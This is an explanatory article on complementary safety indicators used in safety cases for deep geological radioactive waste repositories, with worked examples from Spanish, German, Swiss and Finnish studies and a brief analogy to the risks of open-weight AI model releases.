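# Complementary safety indicators for radioactive waste repositories, and their use in AI safety cases

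## Why a dose calculation alone is not enough

Complementary safety indicators are calculated quantities that help engineers and regulators judge whether an underground repository for radioactive waste is safe. Analysts use them alongside the standard measure, the radiation dose that people near the site might receive thousands of years from now. That dose depends on guesses about where those people will live, what they will eat and where they will get water. Complementary indicators, such as the amount of radioactive material that leaves the rock each year, need fewer of these guesses. Analysts compare them with the natural radioactivity of rock and groundwater.

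### The repository and its safety case

A deep geological repository is a set of tunnels several hundred metres underground that operators fill with waste and then seal permanently. It is meant for the most hazardous and long-lived waste, mainly spent nuclear fuel and the high-level waste left after reprocessing. This waste needs to stay isolated for hundreds of thousands of years, far longer than anyone can promise to guard a storage building.

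The design puts several barriers between the waste and the surface. The innermost is the waste form, the solid that holds the radioactive atoms, which is uranium oxide for spent fuel and glass for reprocessing waste. A metal container surrounds the waste form, and a buffer of bentonite surrounds the container. Bentonite is a dense clay that water can barely flow through, so dissolved substances must diffuse slowly across it. The last barrier is the rock. Becker, Buhmann and colleagues (2002), in *Testing of Safety and Performance Indicators (SPIN)*, recalculated four national studies of repositories in granite, from Spain, Germany, Switzerland and Finland. The repositories lay 500 to 1,000 metres down, with a third to three quarters of a metre of bentonite around each container.

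Before an authority licenses such a facility, the developer has to present a safety case, which is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that something is safe enough for a stated decision. *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013), a guide from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), describes what the case must show for the time after closure. The repository has to contain the waste and keep it away from people. Nobody can guarantee complete containment for as long as the waste stays dangerous, so the developer must also show that whatever escapes poses no unacceptable risk. The developer can't rely on future societies to keep the repository safe, so the case can't take credit for monitoring after closure, and it can count on archives and warning markers for a few centuries at most.

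The developer has to show, with reasonable confidence, that the ways the site and the barriers could change stay within certain bounds, but does not have to forecast what will happen.

### Activity, dose and radiotoxicity

Activity is the number of radioactive decays per second in a quantity of material, measured in becquerels (Bq). It is a poor guide to harm because some radionuclides (radioactive kinds of atom) do much more damage per decay than others once they are inside the body.

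Dose is based on the energy that radiation deposits in the body, weighted for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the tissue, and is measured in sieverts (Sv). Repository studies usually report the effective dose rate, which is the calculated dose in Sv per year to an average member of the most exposed group.

Radiotoxicity lies between activity and dose. To calculate it, analysts multiply the activity of each radionuclide by the dose an adult would receive per becquerel swallowed, and add up the results. For example, iodine-129 gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ Sv per becquerel, about 170 times as much as technetium-99, so a million becquerels of iodine-129 have a radiotoxicity of 0.11 Sv.

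Radiotoxicity is easily confused with the dose a person receives because both are measured in sieverts. Radiotoxicity is the dose that would result if someone swallowed the whole quantity of material, which is usually impossible. The 6,640 tonnes of fuel in the Spanish study initially have a radiotoxicity of about 8 × 10¹¹ Sv.

### From container to person

Iodine-129 is a good radionuclide to follow because it dissolves easily, barely sticks to clay or rock, and has a half-life of 15.7 million years.

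Radioactive material can escape only after its container fails, so the first assumption in a dose calculation is how long the containers last. In the German and Swiss studies, the steel containers fail after 1,000 years. In the Spanish study, all 3,600 containers fail together after 1,300 years. The Finnish study modelled a single copper-iron container. In one scenario it has a hole of five square millimetres from the start, and in another it is completely gone after 10,000 years.

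To model how iodine moves through the buffer and the rock, the analyst next has to assume how fast water flows through the fractures and how strongly iodine sticks to their walls. Water took 25 years to pass through the rock in the Finnish study and 8,400 in the Spanish one, and the iodine took about as long because both models left out sticking. In the Swiss study, water took 100 years, but the iodine took about 71,000 because the model included slight sticking. The studies used different sites and models, so the spread in these times does not measure the uncertainty at any one site. The delay also matters less than it seems to for iodine-129, because less than half a percent of it decays in 71,000 years.

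The iodine then reaches water that people can use, and the analyst has to choose the volume of water it mixes into. In the German and Swiss studies, the release mixes into large aquifers. In the Spanish study it mixes into a river, and in the Finnish study into a volume typical of a simple well scenario.

Finally, a dose calculation depends on assumptions about how people live. The Spanish study assumed a self-sufficient community that grows most of its food with river water. In the German study, people drink 800 litres of well water a year. They also eat fish from contaminated ponds, irrigated crops, and the milk and meat of cattle that drink the same water, and they live on contaminated ground. The Finnish study counted only drinking water, assuming that a person drinks 500 litres a year. Each study summarises these habits in a conversion factor, the yearly dose from one becquerel per cubic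 metre of water.

The table shows the effect of the last two assumptions. The first two columns of figures come from Becker and colleagues. The last column is calculated from them, assuming that one million becquerels of iodine-129 leave the rock every year.

| Study | Diluting water (m³ per year) | Dose at 1 Bq/m³ (millionths of a Sv per year) | Dose from 1 million Bq per year (millionths of a Sv per year) |
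|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (SPA-GRS) | 8,000,000 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Spain (ENRESA-2000) | 1,000,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Switzerland (Kristallin-I) | 5,500,000 | 1.13 | 0.21 |
| Finland (TILA-99) | 100,000 | 0.055 | 0.55 |

The same release from the rock gives doses that differ by a factor of about twelve, and the gap would be larger if the Finnish study's small volume of water did not partly offset its sparse diet. The gap is larger for other radionuclides. For tin-126, the German conversion factor is about 3,500 times the Finnish one. Diet does not explain all of that difference, because the German and Swiss studies used older dose coefficients, but the exposure routes that a study includes clearly matter a great deal.

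The radiotoxicity flux, meaning the radiotoxicity that crosses a boundary each year, is 0.11 Sv per year in all four rows. It is calculated at the edge of the rock, so it does not depend on the river or the diet. This independence is useful, but it is also a weakness, because the factor of twelve between the doses is partly real. People who depend on a small well are worse off than people above a large aquifer, even when the flux is the same.

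The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *Safety indicators in different time frames* (1994) arranges these quantities in a sequence. It starts with flux through the barriers, followed by flux from the geosphere (the rock and deep groundwater) into the biosphere (the surface environment, including the water, soil and food that people use), concentration in the environment, individual dose, risk, and finally the effect on health. Each step in the sequence brings in more processes and more uncertainty.

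### What becomes less certain with time

The IAEA thought it reasonable to assume that the surface would stay much like today's for roughly the first 10,000 years after closure, because people have farmed for about that long and will presumably want to keep conditions that suit farming. Between 10,000 and a million years, that assumption no longer holds. Ice ages may occur, sea level could drop by up to 140 metres, and the range of possible landscapes and ways of life becomes too wide to model reliably. Deep rock at a well-chosen site changes much less over the same period. The IAEA expected no major tectonic changes there, and so no major change in how contaminants move. It thought any assessment beyond a million years would have little credibility, and at around ten million years mountain building and continental drift make the geology unpredictable too.

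The future behaviour of deep rock is easier to predict than that of people because there is better evidence for it. Very old groundwater at depth is a sign that water there has hardly moved. Geologists can reconstruct how past climate changes affected a site and extrapolate from that, and developers look for places where the deep rock is largely isolated from events at the surface. Where evidence is lacking, an analyst can choose a pessimistic value and defend it on physical grounds, as the Finnish study did when it assumed that a container disappeared. Assumptions about human behaviour are harder to defend, since no measurement taken today can show whether anyone will irrigate crops above the site in 100,000 years. Pessimistic assumptions about diet also have no natural limit short of one person swallowing the entire release, which is the absurd case that the radiotoxicity flux calculates.

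Dilution is one of the less certain steps, because rivers shift and aquifers change with the climate. Becker and colleagues counted dilution factors and the routes through the biosphere among the inputs whose uncertainty grows with time.

Even a perfectly calculated dose is a weaker measure of harm in the far future. The NEA cites the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations underlie most national dose limits, as saying that effective dose loses its direct connection to health damage after a few generations, because society and human characteristics change. Doses calculated for the far future can still help compare designs, but they don't estimate how many people would fall ill.

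One option would be to stop calculating at 10,000 years. The IAEA rejected a fixed cut-off of this kind because radioactive material from a deep repository may take considerably longer than that to reach the surface, and the assessment would end before the exposure began. Another option is to calculate every far-future dose with an agreed "reference biosphere", a standard set of surface conditions and habits, including diet. IAEA's *Safety indicators for the safety assessment of radioactive waste disposal* (2003) treats this as conceptually similar to using complementary indicators, since both are ways of coping with an unknowable biosphere, and a safety case can combine them. That comparison seems right. A reference biosphere keeps the result in a familiar unit, but it also makes the result look more like a prediction than it is.

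Leaving out the biosphere does not reduce uncertainty about the rock. If the analyst has missed a fast fracture, the calculated flux and dose will both be wrong. The method is also of little use if someone accidentally drills into the repository, because the waste then bypasses the rock. For these reasons, the IAEA proposed complementary indicators to support dose and risk, and explicitly ruled out replacing either.

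### Safety indicators and performance indicators

A calculated number is evidence of safety only if it can be compared with something. For example, whether a container that lasts 1,000 years lasts long enough depends on how much the waste inside has decayed by then.

Becker and colleagues therefore set strict conditions for a safety indicator. It must measure the safety of the whole repository, include the contributions of all radionuclides, be calculated with the assessment models, and have a reference value that is relevant to safety. Analysts compare the indicator with this value, which is set by regulation or derived from nature. Effective dose rate qualifies because regulators set limits for it. A complementary indicator is a safety indicator that analysts use alongside dose or risk.

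A performance indicator can describe the whole repository or a single part, and one radionuclide or all of them. It needs no safety-related reference value, because engineers use it to compare designs or to understand how a barrier works. One example is the time plutonium takes to cross the clay buffer. Comparing this time with plutonium's half-life shows how much of the plutonium decays on the way, which helps the buffer's designer but does not establish that the repository is safe.

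The distinction between safety indicators and performance indicators is not quite fixed. The IAEA regards safety indicators as a special type of performance indicator. How long the containers last is normally a measure of performance. But if they are expected to last beyond the point at which the waste has become no more radiotoxic than a specified volume of uranium ore, the IAEA accepts the containment time as a complementary safety indicator, with the ore as the reference.

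### How the idea developed

Regulators used measures other than dose before these were called complementary safety indicators. In the 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set criteria for groundwater travel time, container life and release rates. These caused difficulties, and American regulators later went back to standards based on dose and risk. The IAEA set out the idea internationally in a 1994 report, arguing that a long-term safety case works best when it combines several indicators and that dose and risk remain the most fundamental of them. The European SPIN project of 2002 tested candidate indicators on the four granite studies. A year later the IAEA covered the subject at greater length but still found no international consensus on whether or how to use the new indicators. PAMINA, a later European project on methods for assessing repositories, reported in 2011. In 2012 the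 NEA published *Methods for Safety Assessment of Geological Disposal Facilities for Radioactive Waste*, which drew on an issue paper about indicators, and *Indicators in the Safety Case*, which was mainly for developers at an early stage, such as those who had not yet chosen a site. National programmes have drawn on this work. For example, a report from COVRA (2019), the Dutch waste organisation, proposes indicators for the country's OPERA safety case after reviewing the earlier European projects and the IAEA and NEA recommendations.

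### Open-weight AI models

Some decisions about artificial intelligence raise a similar difficulty. An open-weight release publishes an AI model's trained parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Afterwards anyone can copy, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Before the release, the developer can test what the model is able to do, much as a geologist can measure how water moves through granite. But the resulting harm depends on who downloads the model, what they retrain it to do, which other tools they combine it with, and how well prepared their targets are by then. Estimating that harm requires a guess about each of these factors, as calculating a dose requires guesses about wells and diets, and the developer has to decide whether to release the model before knowing any of them.

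## Choosing indicators and calculating them

The models used to calculate dose also produce many intermediate results, such as the amount of each radionuclide held in the clay, the amount crossing into the rock each year and the concentration in a river. Only a few of these help in judging whether a repository is safe. To find them, Becker and colleagues collected the indicators that other researchers had proposed, chose seven to test in the SPIN project, and assessed each against fixed requirements and criteria.

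### From the literature to seven candidates

Most of the proposed safety indicators were doses, risks, concentrations or fluxes. The doses included individual dose, dose to animals and plants, and collective dose, which is the sum of the doses to everyone in the region. Collective dose adds to the assumptions that make individual dose uncertain, because it also needs a forecast of how many people will live nearby. The team did not test risk, which combines the probability of exposure with the probability of harm. Risk is most useful when an assessment gives every scenario a probability, but risk cannot be measured and is hard to explain to the public.

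The proposed concentration indicators were the concentrations of radionuclides in near-surface groundwater, "biosphere water", soil and air. Biosphere water is the water people use for drinking, livestock and irrigation, whether from a well, a river or a lake. The team chose to test the concentration in biosphere water, which is more directly related to human health than the concentration in groundwater, although the analyst has to assume where the release reaches the surface. Soil concentration shows how much radioactive material builds up over a long time, but calculating it requires modelling how radionuclides stick to soil particles and precipitate, and it has no direct link to health. Air concentration is the only proposed indicator that covers radioactive gases, but it covers little else.

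Some researchers also counted site evidence, such as groundwater age, as a safety indicator. The team excluded such evidence because it wanted quantities that the assessment models could calculate.

The table lists the seven candidates and the team's verdicts.

| Candidate | What it measures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dose rate (Sv per year) | Yearly dose to an average member of the most exposed group | Useful, mainly for early times |
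| Radiotoxicity concentration in biosphere water (Sv per m³) | Radiotoxicity in one cubic metre of the water people use | Useful, mainly for medium times |
| Radiotoxicity flux from the geosphere (Sv per year) | Radiotoxicity that leaves the rock each year | Useful, mainly for late times |
| Time-integrated radiotoxicity flux (Sv) | Everything that has left the rock so far, ignoring decay afterwards | Not useful |
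| Radiotoxicity outside the geosphere (Sv) | Everything that has left the rock, allowing for decay afterwards | Not useful |
| Relative activity concentration in biosphere water (no unit) | Each radionuclide's concentration divided by its own reference value, then summed | Unusable until reference values exist |
| Relative activity flux from the geosphere (no unit) | Each radionuclide's flux divided by its own reference value, then summed | Not generally usable, though Finland has set values |

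### Requirements and criteria

The team derived the four basic requirements from its definition of a safety indicator. The indicator must measure the safety of the whole repository, have a safety-relevant reference value, be calculable with existing models, and weight the radionuclides in a way that is relevant to safety. The weighting matters because an indicator has to combine dozens of radionuclides into one number. Adding their becquerels would count a becquerel of technetium-99 the same as a becquerel of iodine-129, although the iodine is far more harmful.

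The team then used four criteria to judge how useful each indicator was:

- It is easy to understand.
- It adds something to the other indicators.
- It leaves out biosphere pathways, meaning the routes by which radionuclides in water reach people through food, drink and their surroundings.
- It leaves out dilution in aquifers.

An indicator could fail a criterion and still be worth using. Effective dose rate fails the last two criteria, but the team kept it as the basic indicator because it measures the effect on people directly and regulators already set limits for it. Radiotoxicity concentration fails only the criterion on dilution. Radiotoxicity flux meets all the requirements and criteria, but this does not make it better than dose, because leaving out uncertain steps helps an indicator meet two of the four criteria, and no criterion covers how closely it relates to human health. The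 scores show which indicators complement dose well and should not be read as a ranking.

The IAEA had proposed a broader test in 1994. It wanted indicators to be reliable, relevant, simple, direct, understandable and practical, but accepted that no single indicator would have all six qualities. It also warned that a set of indicators could become too complex if analysts kept adding to it to try to make it complete. The SPIN list is easier to apply because most of its items can be answered yes or no.

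### Which indicator suits which period

Becker and colleagues recommended calculating all three surviving indicators for all periods and giving each one more weight in the period it suits best.

For the first several thousand years, they preferred the effective dose rate, because the surface environment is still reasonably predictable and dose is the only one of the three indicators that covers every way people might be exposed. From several thousand to several tens of thousands of years, they preferred the radiotoxicity concentration. Calculating it requires no assumptions about diet, but it does require assuming that rivers and aquifers dilute the release as they would today. For hundreds of thousands of years and beyond, when even the dilution is uncertain, they preferred the radiotoxicity flux. The boundaries are loose, and the time around 100,000 years falls between the last two periods.

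Becker and colleagues themselves pointed out a weakness in the case for using flux at late times. The flux calculated for the repository leaves out the aquifer, but the natural flux that analysts compare it with often includes the aquifer. Nobody can measure a natural flux directly, so analysts usually derive it from measured concentrations and assumptions about present-day groundwater flow. The comparison then still depends on that flow, and the team concluded that in such cases flux adds no information beyond concentration.

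### Why the other four failed

The two cumulative indicators, time-integrated flux and radiotoxicity outside the geosphere, failed mainly because they lacked a meaningful reference value. The team calculated a reference value by multiplying the natural yearly flux by the time elapsed, but doubted that it was very relevant to safety.

This comparison also adds little for a mathematical reason. If the yearly flux always stays below a constant reference flux, the running total must also stay below the reference total, so the cumulative comparison cannot reveal a problem that the yearly one misses. It can also hide a yearly flux that exceeds the reference value. For example, if nothing leaves the rock for 100,000 years and the flux then rises to twice the reference value for 1,000 years, the running total is still only about 2% of the reference total.

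The two cumulative indicators were also nearly the same. Their curves differed only after about a million years, when the decay of iodine-129 and caesium-135 outside the rock began to matter. The team considered comparing the radiotoxicity outside the geosphere with the natural radioactivity of river sediments or seawater, but had no obvious way to decide how much sediment or seawater to count.

The relative indicators instead weight each radionuclide by dividing its amount by its reference value. The analyst adds up the results, and the total should be less than one. This method does not assume that someone swallows the material, but it requires a reference value for every radionuclide in the waste, including many that hardly occur in nature. The team could not calculate the relative concentration because it lacked a complete set of reference concentrations.

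Calculating the relative flux was possible because the Finnish regulator had set a yearly release limit for each important long-lived radionuclide. The limit for iodine-129 is 100 million Bq, so a yearly release of 15 million Bq adds 0.15 to the total. However, the regulator derived these limits partly from models of the surface environments that might develop at the Finnish site. The limits therefore bring back some of the uncertainty about the biosphere, and other countries cannot simply adopt them.

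### The IAEA's candidates

The IAEA compared the advantages and disadvantages of possible indicators and in 2003 named three kinds of complementary safety indicator: concentrations and fluxes outside the immediate surroundings of the waste, and containment times. The first two match the SPIN choices.

The IAEA's 1994 report described concentration as a simple measure of local effects. Flux into a large body of water, such as a sea, depends much less on how the local landscape changes, but it does not measure the safety of people living near the repository. The IAEA therefore wanted analysts to pair flux with a more local indicator. This is a good reason to keep radiotoxicity concentration as an indicator even for periods when its dilution factor is doubtful.

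The IAEA and SPIN differ most on the use of time as an indicator. Becker and colleagues treated the time a radionuclide takes to cross a barrier only as a performance indicator. Container lifetime does not fit their definition of a safety indicator either, because analysts usually assume it as a model input. The IAEA liked time because it is easy to understand, but warned in 1994 that time may have little to do with safety.

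The 2003 report dealt with this problem by accepting containment time only for containers that last until about the "crossover time", when the waste is no more radiotoxic than uranium ore or another chosen natural material. The IAEA did not accept the time the waste takes to dissolve or the time radionuclides take to travel through the rock. Some material may leak out slowly as soon as water reaches the waste, and the most mobile radionuclides may get through the rock before they decay.

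Even with this restriction, containment time is hard to use. Most of the crossover times that the IAEA found in the literature in 1994 lay between a few thousand and a few hundred thousand years. The Spanish containers in the SPIN project, with an assumed life of 1,300 years, would fail on any of these estimates. A container that lasts 50,000 years could pass or fail depending on which estimate the analyst picks. The estimates differ because researchers chose different natural materials and measures of hazard, and because radiological data have changed.

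The IAEA was also more interested in soil than the SPIN team was. In its 2003 report, it suggested comparing the amounts of natural and repository-derived material in soils and sediments, including shallow layers where radionuclides can accumulate. The SPIN indicators do not capture this accumulation. Radionuclides from a small flux can build up in soil over a long time even while their concentration in water stays low. But soil is part of the surface environment, and the IAEA expected natural concentrations in it to shift as the climate changes. Soil concentration is therefore more useful for the first several thousand years at a known site than for the far future, when complementary indicators matter most.

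### Three formulas

To calculate each of the three surviving indicators, the analyst multiplies an amount of each radionuclide by a weight and adds up the results. In the formulas, n stands for a radionuclide and Σ means the sum over all radionuclides.

**Effective dose rate (Sv per year) = Σ cₙ × Bₙ**

**Radiotoxicity concentration (Sv per m³) = Σ cₙ × Dₙ**

**Radiotoxicity flux (Sv per year) = Σ sₙ × Dₙ**

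The symbols have the following meanings:

- cₙ is the activity of the radionuclide in one cubic metre of biosphere water, in Bq per m³.
- sₙ is the activity that leaves the rock each year, in Bq per year.
- Dₙ is the ingestion dose coefficient, the dose to an adult from swallowing one becquerel, in Sv per Bq.
- Bₙ is the study's biosphere dose conversion factor, in Sv per year for each Bq per m³ of water.

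Dₙ comes from tables that the International Commission on Radiological Protection compiled from knowledge of the human body. Bₙ requires the same kind of knowledge and a description of how people live. Becker and colleagues added the dose from short-lived decay products to Dₙ where the tables left it out, which sometimes makes a large difference. For radium-226, it raises the coefficient almost eightfold, from 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.17 × 10⁻⁶ Sv per Bq.

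If the whole release mixes into a volume of water Q each year, then cₙ = sₙ ÷ Q, and the radiotoxicity concentration is the radiotoxicity flux divided by Q. The two indicators rise and fall together as long as Q stays constant. Dose can change differently, because the ratio of Bₙ to Dₙ varies from one radionuclide to another.

### A worked example from Spain

The Spanish study, ENRESA-2000, shows how the three indicators are related. Its calculated radiotoxicity flux from the rock peaks at 1.6 Sv per year. Most of this comes from iodine-129, so the example treats all of it as iodine-129. The SPIN data give an ingestion dose coefficient of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ Sv per Bq for iodine-129. This matches the value in the international tables because iodine-129 decays directly into stable xenon and has no radioactive decay products to add.

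| Step | Calculation | Result | Assumption that enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotoxicity flux | Output of the transport model | 1.6 Sv per year | Containers fail after 1,300 years and iodine does not stick to clay or rock |
| Activity flux | 1.6 ÷ (1.1 × 10⁻⁷) | 1.45 × 10⁷ Bq per year | All the radiotoxicity is iodine-129 |
| Activity concentration | 1.45 × 10⁷ ÷ 10⁶ | 14.5 Bq per m³ | The release mixes fully into a river carrying one million m³ a year |
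| Radiotoxicity concentration | 14.5 × (1.1 × 10⁻⁷) | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ Sv per m³ | An adult swallows the water |
| Dose from drinking | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 | 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ Sv per year | A person drinks half a cubic metre a year and has no other exposure |

The first row contains more assumptions than any other. The Spanish analysts modelled the release from one container and multiplied it by 3,600, assuming that every container behaves the same way. They also had to assume how fast the fuel dissolves and how water moves through the rock. All three indicators depend on these assumptions.

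Based on iodine-129's half-life, the activity in the second row is equivalent to about two grams of it a year. This release is plausible because the repository's 6,640 tonnes of fuel hold about 9.4 × 10¹² Bq of iodine-129, enough to sustain the peak release for roughly 640,000 years. That iodine makes up only about one millionth of the fuel's radiotoxicity at closure, yet it dominates the release from the rock.

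The third row extends the calculation beyond the geosphere, so the analyst has to make an assumption about the surface. The assumed flow of one million cubic metres a year is about 32 litres per second, typical of a small stream. If the flow doubled, the concentration and the dose would halve.

Assuming that everything is iodine does not affect the radiotoxicity concentration, because the calculation divides by the dose coefficient in the second row and multiplies by it again in the fourth. Dividing 1.6 Sv per year by one million cubic metres per year gives the same answer, which agrees with the peak that Becker and colleagues reported. Converting to becquerels is still useful because it gives the activity used in the dose formula.

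The half cubic metre of drinking water in the last row comes from the Finnish study. At the German study's 0.8 cubic metres, the dose from drinking would be about 1.3 microsieverts (millionths of a sievert) a year. The Spanish study's conversion factor for iodine-129, which also covers food grown with river water, is 1.99 × 10⁻⁷ Sv per year for each Bq per m³. At 14.5 Bq per m³, this gives about 2.9 microsieverts a year, more than three times the figure for drinking half a cubic metre. This result depends on the iodine assumption, because another radionuclide would have a different conversion factor.

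### What weighting by ingestion leaves out

Radiotoxicity measures only the harm from swallowing a radionuclide directly. It does not include inhaled dust, radiation from contaminated ground, or the buildup of some elements in plants and animals that people eat. These omissions matter more because they affect some radionuclides more than others.

The German study, SPA-GRS, shows how large the effect can be, because its conversion factors cover food and contaminated ground as well as drinking water. Dividing a radionuclide's conversion factor by its ingestion coefficient gives the volume of water a person would have to drink in a year to receive the dose the study calculates from all routes together. The table is calculated from the SPIN data.

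| Radionuclide | Ingestion coefficient (Sv per Bq) | German conversion factor (Sv per year at 1 Bq per m³) | Equivalent drinking water (m³ per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-129 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 |
| Radium-226 | 2.17 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 |
| Caesium-135 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 43 |
| Carbon-14 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 170 |
| Tin-126 | 5.07 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,700 |

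People in the German study drink 0.8 cubic metres of water a year. Drinking therefore accounts for about a quarter of the dose from iodine-129 but less than half a percent of the dose from carbon-14. Most of the rest of the carbon-14 dose probably comes from food, since plants and animals build carbon into their tissues and carbon-14's radiation is too weak to do much harm from outside the body. For tin-126, radiation from the ground is the more likely source of the dose, because tin-126's decay products emit penetrating gamma rays.

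The German analysts used older dose coefficients than the ones in the second column, so these volumes are approximate. The pattern also holds with the newer coefficients. The Spanish analysts used those, and their conversion factors give 1.8 cubic metres for iodine-129 and 27 cubic metres for carbon-14.

These differences can change which radionuclide appears most important. Suppose a cubic metre of water contains ten becquerels of carbon-14 and one of iodine-129. The carbon-14 provides 73% of the dose calculated with the German conversion factors, but only 5% of the radiotoxicity calculated with the ingestion coefficients.

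Similarly, in the German SPIN study, Becker and colleagues found that carbon-14 and caesium-135 largely determined how the dose changed over time, and carbon-14 produced the peak. Iodine-129 determined the radiotoxicity concentration almost on its own. They concluded that drinking water was not the main exposure route. Anyone who looked only at the radiotoxicity concentration would have thought that carbon-14 hardly mattered.

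The German and Spanish studies calculated the same peak flux, 1.6 Sv per year, and similar peak doses, even though the German aquifer diluted the release eight times as much. If the whole German flux had been iodine-129, the German dose would have been about 0.7 microsieverts a year, a quarter of the Spanish dose. Carbon-14 accounted for much of the rest of the German dose, though it contributed very little to the flux.

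Preferring different indicators at different times partly protects against understating the importance of carbon-14. Its half-life is about 5,700 years, so less than one atom in 100,000 remains after 100,000 years. It is a problem mainly in the early and medium periods, and the dose calculation, which does include food, carries the most weight in the early period. Caesium-135 has a half-life of 2.3 million years, so it is still present when flux is the preferred indicator. In the German study, weighting by ingestion understates its importance relative to iodine-129 by a factor of about thirteen.

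The omissions also affect comparisons with nature, which are fair only if weighting by ingestion leaves out roughly the same share of the harm from natural radionuclides as from those in the waste. Radium-226, which forms naturally from uranium, has an equivalent volume of about 7 cubic metres, not far from that of iodine-129. But the volume for carbon-14 is about 25 times that of radium-226. If a repository released mainly carbon-14, the radiotoxicity of the release could look small beside that of natural groundwater even if the doses were similar.

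Other ways of weighting also have problems. In 1994 the IAEA mentioned the option of treating every artificial radionuclide as being as toxic as natural alpha emitters. Uranium-238 is one of these, and counting a becquerel of technetium-99 as a becquerel of uranium-238 would overstate the technetium's ingestion dose by a factor of about 70. Using the full conversion factors would bring back the assumptions about diet that complementary indicators are meant to avoid. Weighting by ingestion is a reasonable compromise if the analyst also calculates the dose and checks whether the same radionuclides dominate both results.

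None of these weightings covers chemical poisoning. The IAEA noted in 2003 that swallowing uranium may do as much harm chemically as through its radiation, and that a safety case may also have to consider metals such as lead and cadmium. Non-radioactive forms of these metals have zero radiotoxicity, so they need a separate assessment.

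## Setting reference values from natural radioactivity

The Spanish study's peak concentration, 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ Sv per cubic metre, still needs a reference value. For dose, analysts can use the regulatory limit, which was between 0.1 and 0.3 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year in the countries Becker and colleagues surveyed. Regulators have rarely set levels for radiotoxicity concentration or flux, although Finland's release limits draw partly on natural fluxes. Analysts therefore derive most reference values from the radioactivity already in rock and groundwater. They argue that a release that is small compared with natural levels cannot change people's exposure much.

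Reference values for the flux are easy to calculate, but published ones range from 0.1 to 60 Sv per year. A repository that released 1 Sv per year would be at ten times the lowest value but far below the highest.

### A reference concentration for granite

Most of the radiotoxicity in natural groundwater comes from uranium, thorium and their decay products. Uranium-238 decays through a chain that includes radium-226, radon-222, lead-210 and polonium-210, and ends in stable lead. Laboratories often measure only the mass of uranium and thorium in a water sample, so the analyst has to work out how much of each decay product the sample contains.

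Becker and colleagues assumed that the decay chains were in secular equilibrium, where every member of a chain has the same activity as the parent. This happens when the parent decays much more slowly than its products, which build up until each one decays as fast as it forms. Rock that has lain undisturbed for a couple of million years is close to this state.

This assumption lets one coefficient stand for a whole chain. The ingestion dose coefficients of the longer-lived members of the uranium-238 chain add up to 2.48 × 10⁻⁶ Sv per becquerel of uranium-238, about 55 times the coefficient of uranium-238 alone. Lead-210 and polonium-210 supply three quarters of the total. For water that contains one microgram of uranium per litre, the calculation runs as follows:

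- One microgram per litre is 0.001 grams per cubic metre, and 99.28% of it is uranium-238.
- A gram of uranium-238 has an activity of 12,400 Bq, so the water contains 12.3 Bq per cubic metre.
- Multiplying by 2.48 × 10⁻⁶ gives about 30 microsieverts per cubic metre.

The team collected measurements from many groundwaters and found that radiotoxicity concentrations varied by a factor of more than a thousand. It kept the data that seemed most representative of conditions at possible repository sites in granite.

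| Groundwater | Typical uranium content (micrograms per litre) |
|---|---|
| Northern Switzerland, deep | 4.2 |
| Glattfelden, Switzerland, near the surface | 1.2 |
| Finland, deep | 0.68 |
| Finland, shallow | 0.01 |
| Czech granite regions, shallow | 15 (probably a misprint for 1.5) |

These figures are means for Switzerland and medians for the other two countries. The Czech figure looks wrong because 1.5 reproduces the team's final result and 15 does not. Individual samples of deep Finnish groundwater ranged from less than 0.01 to 643 micrograms per litre.

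The team averaged the figures on a logarithmic scale, which keeps one high value from dominating. This gave 0.55 micrograms per litre, whereas an ordinary average would have given almost three times as much. At that concentration, the uranium-238 chain contributes 17 microsieverts per cubic metre. Adding potassium-40, rubidium-87, thorium and uranium-235 brings the total to 20 microsieverts per cubic metre (2 × 10⁻⁵ Sv/m³), which became the SPIN reference value. The team thought the true range probably extended at least a factor of ten in each direction, and offered the value only for testing indicators, not for regulation.

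### How far groundwater departs from equilibrium

Flowing water separates the members of a decay chain. Thorium and polonium stick to mineral grains and hardly dissolve. Radium dissolves more easily, and radon is an unreactive gas that escapes from the rock into the water.

*Safety and Performance Indicators for Repositories in Salt and Clay Formations* (Wolf, Rübel and colleagues, 2008), a report from the German research organisation GRS, gives average activities in German drinking water that show how large the differences are.

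| Chain | Radionuclide | Activity (Bq per m³) |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-238 | Uranium-238 | 5.0 |
| | Radium-226 | 5.0 |
| | Radon-222 | 5,900 |
| | Lead-210 | 1.5 |
| | Polonium-210 | 0.5 |
| Thorium-232 | Thorium-232 | 0.1 |
| | Radium-228 | 3.0 |

In secular equilibrium, all the nuclides in a decay chain would have the same activity. In the water, radon-222 is more than a thousand times as active as uranium-238, and radium-228 is thirty times as active as thorium-232.

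These data can be used to test the SPIN method. Applying its chain coefficients to the uranium and thorium in German drinking water gives about 13 microsieverts per cubic metre, while adding up the measured radionuclides gives 7.7. The method more than doubles the contribution of the uranium-238 chain and understates that of the thorium chain about twentyfold, but thorium is so scarce in the water that the total is off by less than a factor of two. This error is small compared with the differences between wells. The result supports the SPIN team's view that equilibrium is a reasonable first approximation for the total, though it would give poor estimates for individual radionuclides.

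### A stricter value from German drinking water

Wolf and colleagues started from the measured total of 7.7 microsieverts per cubic metre, reasoning that people drink this water without apparent harm. They then tried to keep the reference value low, because staying below a low value is more convincing.

They left out potassium-40, which does not accumulate in the body. For radon, they used the lower of two published dose coefficients that differed by a factor of ten. With the higher one, the total would have been about 26 microsieverts per cubic metre. They set the reference value at one third of the natural level, rounded down to 2 microsieverts per cubic metre.

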